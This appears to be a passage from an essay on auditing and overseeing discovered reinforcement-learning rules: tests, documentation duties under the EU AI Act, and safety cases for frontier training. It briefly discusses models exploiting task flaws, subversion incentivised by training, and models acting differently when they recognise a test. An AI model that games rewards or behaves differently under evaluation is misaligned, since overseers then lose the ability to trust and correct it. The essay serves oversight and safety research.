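An overseer can also transform an input before the rule receives it. For example, the imaginary rule B clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so it prefers two rewards of 1 to a single reward of 5. If the program divides every reward by the largest one so far, the 5 becomes 1, the others become 0.2 each, and the clipping has no effect. A rule that levels off gradually would still make mistakes. If it applies tanh to each scaled reward, a single reward of 100 counts as tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, while two rewards of 45 count as 2 × tanh(0.45) ≈ 0.84, although they add up to only 90. Scaling also makes ordinary rewards tiny after one very large one, and Disco103 learned least reliably from very small rewards in Luo's tests.

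Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) constrains the discovered rule's output through built-in drift conditions. These exclude any "penalty" that rewards the agent for moving away from its current policy, and they secure the theoretical guarantee of improvement. They do not ensure protection against large steps, because a penalty of zero everywhere meets all of them. The guarantee applies to whatever reward the designers supplied. If that reward is badly chosen, the guarantee is only that the idealised agent will become very good at earning it.

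A learned optimiser keeps the human-written loss, which rules out a hidden objective in the loss itself. The optimiser might still push the agent in some other direction. Optim4RL's formula prevents this for small steps. The change in the loss after a small update is approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_i g_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight i. In Optim4RL, $g_i$ and $\Delta\theta_i$ always have opposite signs, so no term can be positive. With gradients of 2 and −1 and weight changes of −0.01 and 0.03, the loss falls by about 0.05. This holds whatever the optimiser's own weights are, but only for the data in the current batch, and many different policies can have the same low loss.

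OPEN has no such condition, but an engineer can compute the same sum at every update. A long run of positive values would be a reason to stop training and investigate.

Restrictions can hold a rule back, as they did in Coin Game, or help it to work at all, as they did for Optim4RL.

### Testing a frozen rule

Limits of this kind don't show how well agents will learn, so an overseer also has to train some agents. Luo's audit of Disco103 provides a ready-made set of tests that vary the length of training, the size of rewards, whether the environment resets, how the task changes and how much exploration the task requires. Several of the results show that a single test can easily mislead.

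The result of testing learning rules on a change of task can depend on which change is made. When Luo reversed the observations in the catching game partway through training, Disco103's agents finished with a score of 0.99 and A2C's with 0.33. When Luo reversed the sign of the rewards instead, both finished close to 1. An overseer who tried only the second change would have found no difference between the rules.

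Removing resets from a game can also remove the signal that marks the end of an episode. A2C scored 0.996 on ordinary Catch. When Luo hid this signal but let the game reset as before, the score fell to 0.0007. Adding an artificial signal every 29 steps raised it to 0.992. In a game that never resets, an overseer might blame continuous play for a failure that the missing signal alone can cause.

In the exploration task Deep Sea, Luo recorded separately whether agents ever found the reward and whether they were still collecting it at the end of training. At a depth of 14, A2C's agents found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but their final success rate was zero. From the final score alone, it would have looked as if the agents had failed to explore, when most had found the reward but failed to learn from it.

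How many agents are enough depends on how rare a failure matters. Luo trained 12 per condition in many of the tests. If all 12 succeed, the true failure rate could still be 22%, because

$$0.78^{12}\approx 0.05$$

and so a rule that fails that often would pass about one time in twenty. To bring the limit down to 1%, an overseer needs 299 successes in a row. In Luo's main Catch experiment, each run took 116,000 steps, so 299 runs would take about 35 million, far less than a single ordinary Atari run. With Atari agents that train for 200 million steps each, the total would be about 60 billion, more than the 34.2 billion steps in the search for Disco57. Testing is therefore cheap for small agents and very expensive for large ones. A rule may also fail only when two conditions coincide, such as small rewards and a change of task, and covering the combinations multiplies the number of runs.

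Luo proposes that future searches optimise directly for these qualities instead of average scores alone. This would probably produce more robust rules, but it would also make the tests part of training, so an overseer would need new tests that the search had not used.

### Rules that keep changing

A test result applies only to the rule that the tester ran. This causes little difficulty for Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), because a formula always returns the same output for the same inputs. Disco103 is harder. One step of it, as Luo describes it, has the form

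$$(u_t,\;m_{t+1},\;z_{t+1})=U_\eta(\tau_t,\;m_t,\;z_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the update for the agent, $\tau_t$ the recent experience and predictions, $m_t$ the lifetime memory, and $z_t$ the other quantities that persist, such as running averages. The weights η stay fixed, but $m_t$ and $z_t$ depend on the agent's whole history. Tests would have to cover the values $m_t$ and $z_t$ will take in the real training run, which nobody knows beforehand.

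Freezing the memory partway through removes much of this uncertainty. On a larger version of Catch, agents scored 0.951 when Luo froze their memory after 400 updates, 0.974 when the memory kept changing, and 0.790 when Luo kept it at zero. For a small loss of performance, an overseer would get a rule with a fixed memory and could test that exact version on other agents. However, the running averages would still change, and each agent would end up with its own frozen memory.

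FRODO, which learns its objective during the agent's only lifetime, also changes η. By the time a tester has trained new agents with a copy of the rule, the original rule has changed. The copy was also adapted to one agent at one stage of its training, so its effect on an untrained agent may reveal little about its effect on the original agent. The practical alternative is to keep a record detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

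Oh and colleagues made the DiscoRL search deterministic and saved its state, so they could trace a change in the rule to the stage of the search where it arose. Suppose the finished rule gives its agents an unwanted habit that the untrained rule did not. If the habit stays once it appears, researchers can test the middle saved state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeat until they find the stage where the habit appeared. With 1,000 saved states, this takes about ten tests. They can then rerun that stage without one of the environments and check whether the habit still develops. If the search were not deterministic, a different outcome might be due to chance.

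This kind of record can show where a trait came from, but not what the rule will do in a new environment. An outsider without the saved states would also have to repeat the whole search first.

### What a provider could write down

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to keep some records. Article 53 sets out the duty, and Annexes XI and XII list what the records must contain. The Transparency Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard form for companies that sign the code.

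In the *Model Documentation Form*, a provider describes its training methods, its key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", in a recommended 400 words. Another entry of about 200 words covers how and why the provider made those choices. The sample answer mentions the Adam optimiser, a standard loss for predicting the next word, and later training on human preferences.

A provider that used Celo2 could write "Celo2" in place of "Adam" and leave the rest of that answer unchanged. With a rule like DiscoRL, it could truthfully write that the policy moves towards targets from a frozen network of about 754,000 weights, list the network's inputs, and explain that a search chose the weights to maximise agents' returns in 103 environments. This would describe what the search optimised, but the provider would not know what the targets favour in a new setting, and would need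 to disclose that to answer honestly.

Such an answer would probably be acceptable, since the entry requires only a general description. The form has no separate place for a trained learning rule, the environments used to find it, or the results of tests on it. One entry is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash (a digital fingerprint of a file), but this applies only to the trained model. An overseer who wanted to repeat the training would also need a fingerprint of the rule.

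Providers give the training description to the EU's AI Office and national authorities only on request, and not to companies that build products on the model. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, says it is crucial that providers understand their models well, both to help other companies integrate them and to meet the Act's obligations. This is a much weaker demand than being able to explain a learning rule.

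### Safety cases for training

A safety case requires more, because its author has to defend a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to training itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models), though it called full safety cases an aspiration for now. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026), developers would clean their training data, penalise models for exploiting flaws in a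 task, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, store tamper-proof records, and monitor models with a system that can pause a run automatically. None of the measures in that account concerns the rule that turns rewards into weight changes.

That omission is reasonable if the rule is a familiar one, but a discovered rule would weaken one of the safeguards, penalising a model for cheating, which helps only if the penalty makes cheating less likely. Rule B's agents, for instance, would accept a penalty of 100 to get two rewards of 1. A safety case for a discovered rule would also need to claim that penalties of the size in use reliably suppress the behaviour they follow. Developers could test this by training fresh agents with the frozen rule on tasks where cheating is possible. Other safeguards, such as sandboxes and monitoring, don't depend on how the model learned.

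In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also agreed to let outside organisations check some of its claims. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of four assessors, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine claims including "Training did not incentivize subversion". In its first stage, it will have access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions during training.

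An assessor can learn much of what training encouraged from the rewards and training data if the learning rule was written by hand. Under a discovered rule, the same rewards could encourage something else, so the assessor would also need the rule's weights, its memory at each stage and enough computing power to run it. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It plans to help establish best practice but does not seek to impose requirements.

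All this would matter more if developers already trained frontier models with discovered rules, but there is no clear sign that they do. On DiscoRL's project page, Oh and colleagues report results for game-playing agents and mention no frontier model. Luo names PPO and GRPO, two related methods designed by people, as the objectives behind language models that improve through reinforcement learning. The lack of reports is weak evidence, though, because a company can use a discovered rule without announcing it, and the EU form would not make that use public.

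### Whether understanding has to come first

Hubinger and colleagues give a general reason to understand a training process before relying on it. If a learning algorithm produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, the algorithm's safety properties may not carry over to that system. Good test results don't prove that they have, as the red-doors example showed. They add that the conditions that produce such systems are very poorly understood, and that knowing these conditions would help developers predict and discourage such systems. A discovered rule has biases that nobody chose, which would make the conditions harder to learn.

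Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, questions whether established safety engineering can fill the gap. Safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then specify the conditions in which they will argue that the system is safe. Long argues that with highly capable AI, these methods quickly run into unsolved scientific problems. Researchers also study these problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they behave.

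When an agent is trained with a discovered rule, it is unclear whether an assessment should cover only the agent or also the rule, its lifetime memory and the environments that shaped it. The conditions of use are also hard to specify, because the agent's behaviour changes the experience that the rule receives.

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), according to Luo, that imitating a fixed body of human data cannot replace open-ended learning from interaction. Silver also helped develop DiscoRL. Its developers say that learned components have replaced AI's other hand-made parts, and that the natural next step is to learn the learning algorithm too. Their best evidence is that the rule improved as they added environments, without anyone having to work out why. They suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning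 algorithms.

This is a strong reason to search for rules, but it doesn't show that an unread rule is safe to use. That also depends on whether tests can find the important failures in time. Luo's audit gives some evidence that they can, because experiments on a working rule led to practical warnings about small rewards and transplanted memories long before anyone had a theory of how the rule works. On this view, people begin to understand a rule by using it under controlled conditions. Goldie and colleagues see a trade-off between interpretability and performance. They value interpretability because it helps people analyse an algorithm's safety implications, and they expect some users to give up some performance for it.

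Much of the disagreement depends on how much harm an undetected failure would do. If a game-playing agent learns the wrong thing, its developers lose some computing time and learn something about the rule. Testing first makes sense there, and is how researchers learned most of what they know about Disco103. The argument for understanding first is much stronger for a model whose mistakes people could not undo, or one that might behave differently when it recognises a test. For such models, a learned optimiser with a readable loss is easier to justify than a rule that sets the targets itself.
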